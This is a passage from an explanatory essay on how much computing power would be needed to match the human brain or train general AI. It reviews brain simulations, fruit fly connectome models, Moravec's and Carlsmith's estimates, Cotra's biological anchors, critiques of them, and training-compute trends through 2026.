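*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) notes that the Digital Brain had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). It concludes that the largest supercomputers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. That conclusion is reasonable if the simulation may run slowly, but the comparison leaves out the fact that the Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time.

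It also depends on the synapse count. Wang and Aimone assume 10¹⁵ synapses, ten times as many as CerebroSim simulated. At 13 bytes per synapse, storing them would take all of LineShine's 13 petabytes of memory.

The slowdown matters most for learning. If a simulated brain had to learn as a child does, 20 years of experience would take 1,300 years at the Digital Brain's speed. Wang and Aimone point out that the changes behind learning typically take seconds, but can take months when the brain grows new neurons or restructures its synapses. Many brain disorders also develop over weeks or months, so Wang and Aimone would ideally like simulations to run much faster than real time. They also suspect that adding learning and the branches of neurons could greatly increase the computation needed, and might make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

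An emulation copied from an adult brain would start with the adult's knowledge, so it would not have to go through a simulated childhood. Lack of computing is therefore a serious obstacle to raising a simulated brain from infancy but a smaller one to running a copy of an adult brain. However, making the copy requires a far more complete map and better measurements than anyone has.

Some new projects begin by collecting data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It adds that doubts remain about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

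### Fruit flies, whose wiring is known

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fruit fly brain that uses integrate-and-fire neurons and connections from a real connectome. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives its size as about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Running it in real time takes less than 10¹⁰ FLOP/s by the event-driven method, which is under 1 percent of a laptop's peak.

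When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. The team tested some predictions by switching on the same neurons in living flies. The correct predictions are much stronger evidence than the Digital Brain's match with brain scans, because nobody had adjusted the fly model to reproduce the experimental results.

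The model has succeeded only on fairly direct paths from the senses to movement. It leaves out neuromodulators, so it probably can't predict how hunger changes a fly's response to sugar.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model of this kind to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the 139,255-neuron model made the body walk, turn and groom its antennae. It also puts the behaviour's accuracy at 91 percent, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviours the company scored and how.

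It is also unclear how much of the walking the brain model produced. The neurons that drive a fly's leg muscles are in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and a map of the brain alone doesn't include them. Other software therefore had to turn the model's signals into leg movements. If that software could already generate a walking gait, the brain model may have contributed little more than the commands to start, stop and turn.

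The newer map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, could close this gap. Hobbyists have already used it to play video games, including *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. These projects show how little computing such a network needs, but they don't test the model, because there is no data from real flies playing these games to compare it with.

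A better test would be whether the simulated fly can learn. Living flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, but the Eon fly can't form memories because its synapses are fixed. It would need rules for how each kind of synapse changes with experience, and researchers have to get those from experiments on living animals, since a map of a dead brain shows its connections at only one moment.

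## Estimating what the brain's functions would cost without copying its parts

General AI needs a program that can do the brain's work, but the program doesn't have to copy the brain. To estimate how much computing it would take to run such a program, we can pick a part of the brain that researchers understand well, find out how much computing an efficient program needs to do the same job, and scale up. We don't need a wiring diagram, but we do need to know what the part does and how it compares with the rest of the brain.

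### Moravec's retina calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres connect it to the brain, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Performing a million detections ten times per second, at about 100 instructions each, takes the billion instructions per second mentioned earlier, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching all of it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

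If we count an instruction as one FLOP, Moravec's estimate is 100,000 times lower than the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needed to recalculate every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, at most a quarter of what the simplest common neuron model uses. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, because his estimate is for efficient routines that replace whole groups of neurons.

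Moravec expected computers capable of 10¹⁴ operations per second to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a peak speed of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. His hardware forecast was therefore close, but that doesn't show whether he was right about the speed needed to match the brain's functions.

### Testing the steps

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) notes that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. The rate of ten images per second may also be too low. People can't tell separate frames apart above that rate, but they can still notice flicker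 at up to about 50 flashes per second. Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions per detection on his own experience with robots, and Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, expected it to be about right.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain introduces much more uncertainty. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith cites a larger estimate of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina and reduce the total to 4 × 10¹² instructions per second.

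We could also scale by something other than volume, such as the number of neurons. Moravec recalls that he first used neurons and got 10¹³, then switched to volume in the 1990s. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give 10¹².

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Total from Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina | Total from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for the retina |
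|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The last column starts from neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire. One network, trained on salamander cells, takes about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Predicting 2,500 cells from the same small image takes only about a tenth more, so Carlsmith allows 10 million FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina's million output cells. If every cell needed its own network, the retina would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A second network, trained on primate cells, gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

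Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence because the networks predict the timing of individual spikes, which may be more detail than the rest of the brain needs. He would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out multiplied the computing power needed by 10,000 or more, especially since programs that recognise objects in larger colour images can run on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The calculation also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Sandberg objected in 1998 that tissues with different structures can't be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. The retina probably changes less with experience than other brain tissue, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops. Moravec replied that vision is so important that the retina may have evolved to do more computing for its volume than average tissue. If he's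 right, scaling up from the retina gives too high a total. Neither had a measurement that could settle the matter.

### The Deep Blue check

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought that Kasparov, but "hardly anyone else", could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the near-equal match seemed to support the estimate.

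This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's figure were 10¹⁶, an efficiency of one in 3,000 would fit the match equally well. The result also depends on how efficiently the chess program uses computing. A program that played as well as Deep Blue with a hundredth of the computing would lower the estimate for the brain to 10¹², even with no change in Kasparov's brain.

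### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing would be enough to do everything the brain does.

| Method | Starting point | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's figure, or the newer networks | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Programs that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
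| Physical limit | The brain's energy supply | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The **mechanistic method** uses the event-driven count from brain simulations, but with a lower firing rate. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a much narrower range than the 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ that Zanichelli and colleagues quote from the 2008 roadmap. He allows the same range for computing when each neuron fires, and thinks learning probably fits within it too.

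He trusts this method most, but points out that it would fail on a computer chip. An Nvidia V100 has about 20 billion transistors that switch up to a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high, and counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way.

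For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that takes a billion FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. His middle estimate assumes that fully human-level classification would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the brain does it with 1 percent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Dividing 10¹² by that share of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He says he made up both assumptions, and compares the second to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

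**Physical limit.** Carlsmith uses the same energy limit as Sandberg, and calculates that a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, an ordinary computer with the same energy supply couldn't exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit drops to 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, and to 10¹⁹ with today's circuit designs for multiplication. The limit wouldn't apply if the brain computed without erasing bits, which is possible in principle, but Carlsmith thinks this unlikely because neurons waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex releases over ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

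**Communication.** Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves less data per second than a V100, over both short and long distances. If the brain's computing is in proportion to the data it moves, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain with eight supercomputers on a test of how fast they follow links in a large network. Scaling by the supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to links per second gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either calculation, and notes that the comparison with a V100 looks different if it includes memory, because storing one byte per synapse would take thousands of V100s.

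He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are his personal judgements, and he warns that the people he interviewed may favour lower figures than the field as a whole.

Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to building a bridge. If an old bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to bridge it. A better design might need far fewer, and having the bricks doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a bridge. Likewise, a computer may be fast enough to match a brain long before anybody knows what program to run on it.

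### Arguments for a much higher figure

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimated in 2015 that running the brain's algorithms takes at least about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of his total comes from dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs. Dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, so one neuron may do several stages of computation. He multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 updates per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron, 250 dendrite branches, and a factor of 25 for the lingering effects of recent activity.

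The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the product is about 50,000 times too high. In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021), he objects that multiplying synapses by branches implies a separate calculation for every pairing, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could work out what happens on each branch and then combine the results, so the two numbers should be added. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes most of the factor of 25, and reduce the computation roughly another tenfold by skipping synapses that have been silent. These objections seem right to me as arithmetic, but they don't establish the correct figure, and Byrnes did not offer one at the time.

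Dettmers thought his figure was too low, because neurons can learn without firing and can change which genes are active. Byrnes answers that complicated biology may do a simple job. For example, neuroscientists have puzzled for generations over circuits of neurons that produce a steady rhythm, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

Some experimental evidence also supports high figures. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that their network takes about 10 million FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. Running the detailed model itself for that many neurons would take very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP/s, over a hundred times the highest of Carlsmith's physical limits. Most of that work therefore probably goes into simulating chemistry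 rather than reproducing useful computation.

The result is a good reason not to dismiss 10²¹. Still, the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller one might capture everything that affects behaviour. Training networks of different sizes on the same neuron would show how much accuracy each one loses, but it is harder to find out how much accuracy a working brain needs.

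### Arguments for a lower figure

Byrnes later argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed for a program as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses per second and that each takes one FLOP. He expects that writing the brain's algorithms in a form that suits a chip would save perhaps another factor of 100, but he doesn't derive that number.

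One of his examples is a Nintendo games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated the console perfectly struggled to match its speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast. Less exact imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes also thinks that people store far less information than one would expect from their number of synapses. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold about 100 times as much verbal and general knowledge as a person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He later allowed for 100 gigabytes. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes.

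The difference greatly affects the hardware needed. An RTX 4090 can read about a terabyte per second, so it could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second. Reading 100 terabytes once would take 100 seconds, even if they fit on the card. Landauer's memory tests, which gave a few hundred megabytes for a lifetime, support Byrnes's lower estimate. But the tests didn't measure skills, and Byrnes's estimate rests on guesses about GPT-3 and the cortex.

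Commenters replied that a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on dense arithmetic, where few of the numbers are zero. The brain's connections are sparse: most possible connections don't exist. One commenter calculated that filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Skipping the gaps avoids that arithmetic, but the card would then spend its time fetching data, and about 100 cards would be needed to fetch it fast enough. Another commenter estimated the storage needed at 68 terabytes, which would require 960 data-centre chips costing about $24 million.

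David Dalrymple, whom Carlsmith also interviewed, disagrees with Byrnes about learning. He allows about 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, a thousand times as much as Byrnes, because he thinks complicated processes inside the cell control how synapses change. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the total is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He would give a much lower figure for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

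The objection about sparse connections is convincing for any program that keeps the brain's wiring. The Digital Brain's chips, for instance, added up incoming spikes at only 0.03 percent of their peak speed. Byrnes doesn't expect general AI to keep that wiring, so the objection doesn't refute his figure. But his figure then depends on somebody finding a more compact program that does the same work, and we can't tell from a count of synapses whether such a program exists.

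### How papers from 2026 use these numbers

Recent papers mostly use estimates of the brain's computing power as a unit of measurement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to convert forecasts of computing capacity into a possible number of digital minds, meaning AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, to express how much machine thinking the world's energy supply could power. Forecasts of training compute have also built on Carlsmith's estimate.

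The totals depend on the choice of unit. At its peak speed, Colossus 2 equals 29 million brains by Moravec's figure, 2.9 million by Shiller's and 290,000 by Sharma's. Sharma explains that the low end of the range counts only spikes crossing synapses, while the higher figures add computation in the dendrites and slower chemical processes. He calls the unit a rough yardstick and doesn't claim that a computer this fast would reproduce a mind.

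That caution is appropriate, but some conclusions are less sensitive to the uncertainty than others. Shiller also estimates the number of digital minds from the jobs people might want them to do, and expects demand rather than computing to be the main limit. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing would change his count of how many minds the chips could support, but not his estimate of demand.

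### What trained networks can add

If a trained network matches people at a task, the compute it runs on is enough for that task. Estimating the compute for the whole brain then depends on what share of the brain does the same task. Carlsmith cites Eric Drexler's estimate that a speech recognition network running at 10⁹ FLOP/s did the work of at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Drexler's comparison for translation, which matches a network running at 10¹¹ FLOP/s to 1 percent of the brain, gives 10¹³ FLOP/s.

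Recordings from the visual cortex show why these shares are hard to determine. In one study of monkeys, what the animal saw explained a substantial part of the activity in only about half of the neurons. A network trained to classify images accounted for about half of that part. Carlsmith calculates that this is roughly 7 percent of all the activity in the area. The resemblance is real, but we can't conclude from it that the network does 7 percent of the area's work, because the other activity may serve the same task in ways the network misses.

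Some tasks are also hard for the brain but easy for a computer. A person's brain uses a great many spikes to multiply two long numbers, which a computer can do in one FLOP. Vision is a fairer comparison than arithmetic or chess because evolution shaped the brain for it, and language is perhaps in between.

Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the brain's language areas. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a piece of text and then work backwards through the network. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and related ideas, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-3 uses. A commenter who assumed a lower figure for the brain found the two about equal. Both comparisons are valid only if one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as one thought, which nobody has shown.

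If a trained network passed the DeepMind test on all ten faculties, the compute needed to run it would by definition be enough for general AI. The brain might need more or less compute for the same performance. It also learns from much less data, since GPT-3, by the same commenter's estimate, trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person encounters. The compute needed to run GPT-3 doesn't include the compute used to train it.

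## Estimating the cost of training a network instead

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a laptop ten thousand years. OpenAI collected text that people had already written for other reasons, and a program adjusted the network's 175 billion weights until it predicted that text well. This replaced most of the work that makes the other routes expensive, since OpenAI didn't pay anyone to type in facts, as Cycorp did, or to slice and map a brain. Such a project still needs engineers and carefully prepared data, but we can estimate its training compute with a short formula.

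### Counting the operations in a training run

When a network reads one token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight, and this takes about twice as much computing, or 4 FLOP. Weights are also called parameters, so the usual rule is:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

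GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This fits Epoch AI's list, which puts the model just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many recent networks use only some of their weights for each token, and for these the rule should count only the weights used. DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so counting them all would make the estimate 18 times too high.

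If a developer keeps the size of its network secret, an estimator can work out the training computation from the hardware. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, gives the example of a company that reports using 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days. At their 16-bit peak, those chips would do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of the peak, compared with about 1 percent for brain simulations. The company's true total is therefore probably around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

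Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the share of the hardware's peak speed that training achieves is usually a guess. With 90 percent confidence, it considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The formula doesn't give the size of the network that general AI would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it from biology. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra proposed six hypotheses, which she called anchors, for how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.

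The simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimated, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because artificial networks learn less efficiently than people. She then ruled out amounts that companies had already tried, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

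Three other anchors start from a network of roughly the brain's size. She assumed it would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below the brain's number of synapses. The training compute is then the network's FLOP per second, times the seconds of experience in one training example, times the number of examples.

The length of an example, which she called the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This may be as little as one word for predicting text, or years for running a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10¹³ examples, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³), or about 10³¹ FLOP, her median for short horizons.

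The table gives her medians and the probability she assigned to each anchor. The last column shows how long Colossus 2 would need at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computing of a growing brain, and possibly far more | 10²⁸ | 5% | 200 days |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network can learn from examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 550 years |
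| Genome | The network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but each example lasts years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 160,000 years |
| Medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1.6 million years |
| Long horizon | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 5 billion years |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computing of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 5 trillion years |

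The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. A later summary by Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and its medians for those horizons differ from the draft's by a factor of ten.

The **evolution** anchor assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, most of them about as simple as a nematode worm and running at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they do 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and evolution has had about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. Cotra thought the resulting total was probably far more than necessary. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her figures, evolution does that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so the training should have produced something no more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

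The **genome** anchor assumes that evolution searched only through compact genomes that grow into brains, not through all possible brains. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network so compact, since it would need over a million times more computation per parameter than ordinary networks. By the anchor's reasoning, a program that learns new video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one.

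She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her models, training uses fewer examples of longer tasks. If 20 percent of the examples go to the shortest tasks, 20 percent of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the overall horizon is 4.4 years. If the share is 80 percent, the horizon is 15 minutes, so this guess changes the training compute by a factor of about 150,000.

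Cotra estimated a date by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every two to three years while chips got cheaper and budgets grew. Her median estimate was 2050, with about an 8 percent chance before 2030.

### Was 5 percent too low for the lifetime anchor?

Cotra had several reasons for giving the lifetime anchor so little weight. By her estimate, GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with evolved abilities, such as an early sense of faces and objects. And if 10²⁴ FLOP or a little more were enough, companies could already have afforded it. Training AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million, so she thought somebody would have spent a hundred times as much if that could transform the economy.

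Byrnes defended the anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), assuming that the brain uses a learning algorithm quite unlike those of today's networks and that researchers will eventually work it out. If so, the amount of data GPT-3 needed is irrelevant, because a program with the brain's algorithm should learn from about as little data as a person does. Companies' behaviour isn't evidence either, since they can't invest in running an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

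He also thought Cotra had counted the same inefficiency twice by including a factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's figure is already for a computer doing the brain's work, and a program that used the brain's algorithm directly should need less computing power than one that imitated neurons. Byrnes thought there was at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost under $10 million once people understood the algorithm, and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years.

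Byrnes's point about double counting is right for running compute. But Cotra's factor also covers the extra data that artificial networks need, and Byrnes removes that data requirement only by assuming a better algorithm. He didn't answer her point about what babies are born with. He also said that he didn't fully believe his own assumptions, so in the essay he argues for what would happen after a discovery, without estimating when it will come.

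If he is right, computing power is not an obstacle. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour, although some steps of a long education may have to run one after another.

### Does the brain's computing matter at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that general AI requires less computing as its builders understand more. The brain shows how much computing is used by one design that evolution found without understanding anything. We can't infer from that how much human engineers would need in 2030 with what they know by then.

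Yudkowsky drew an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that predicting AI's arrival by matching the brain's computation sounds reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

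He also objected to treating overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. An estimate based on repeating evolution was bound to be too high, because researchers would look for a method that needed less computation. People could predict this without knowing what that method would be.

Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady discount could represent them. He said that her rate, applied to the past, implies that the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, which beat a leading human player in 2016. Researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so even 16 times the computing would almost certainly not have been enough.

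These arguments are strong against using the anchors to predict a year, but weaker against using them as rough bounds. Yudkowsky himself was confident that people who understood intelligence well could build it with less computing than the brain uses. If he is right, the amount of computing the brain uses is an upper bound on what general AI will eventually need to run, which is useful to know even without a date.

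The training anchors can also serve as bounds. Epoch AI suggests treating the date by which developers could train one enormous network as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI, because such training is unusually brute-force and a cleverer approach would get there sooner. The evolution anchor is not a secure upper bound, since it counts only the computing inside nervous systems, and repeating evolution would also mean simulating the animals' bodies and the world they lived in.

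Nobody has established a lower bound on the computation needed to train general AI, whether 10²⁰ FLOP or any other amount.

### The case for far higher needs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. At that rate, a 32-year lifetime would take 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP.

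Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak 16-bit speed would cost $200,000 an hour. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. They put the chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent, allowing for AI that needs much less or much more computing than a brain.

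They gave a 40 percent chance to another step, finding a way for AI to learn faster than people. People take years to learn many jobs from the results of their own decisions, and a program can't easily make those results arrive sooner. They multiplied ten such probabilities and got a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043.

Today's networks suggest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's starting point of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is too high, at least for office work. A network that uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second runs at 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This is five million times less than their figure, and networks of roughly this size already write working software and prove theorems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 percent chance that general AI would need within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's computing, in either direction, but 2 × 10¹³ is well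 below even that range. If such networks can eventually do the rest of what people do, the computing needed to run them won't be the obstacle.

### What the largest training runs have used

Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

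GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's best models are missing from that group, perhaps only because outsiders can't estimate their compute.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, reports that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. This is far less than the $100 billion that Schons estimated for mapping a human brain, and less than the $2 billion that 30 million carefully written assertions would have cost at Cyc's rate of 80 minutes each.

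But the final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Much of this goes on experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and expensive run. Yudkowsky's point applies here, because what the company learns from the experiments makes the final run cheaper.

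More training compute has not always produced a better model. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra training was more effective after the main text-prediction stage. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

The best models still fall short of a good employee on some ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its office, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organization sets for its staff.

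### How much better algorithms have helped

Cotra's medians are for the methods of 2020, so comparing them with a model from 2026 means adjusting for six years of better algorithms. An OpenAI study found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold from 2012, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Both halving times are shorter than the two to three years Cotra assumed.

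| Time for the requirement to halve | Gain from July 2020 to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 terms | Further growth needed to reach 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,500-fold |
| 2 years | 8-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,200-fold |
| 16 months | 25-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 400-fold |
| 8 months | 600-fold | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 18-fold |

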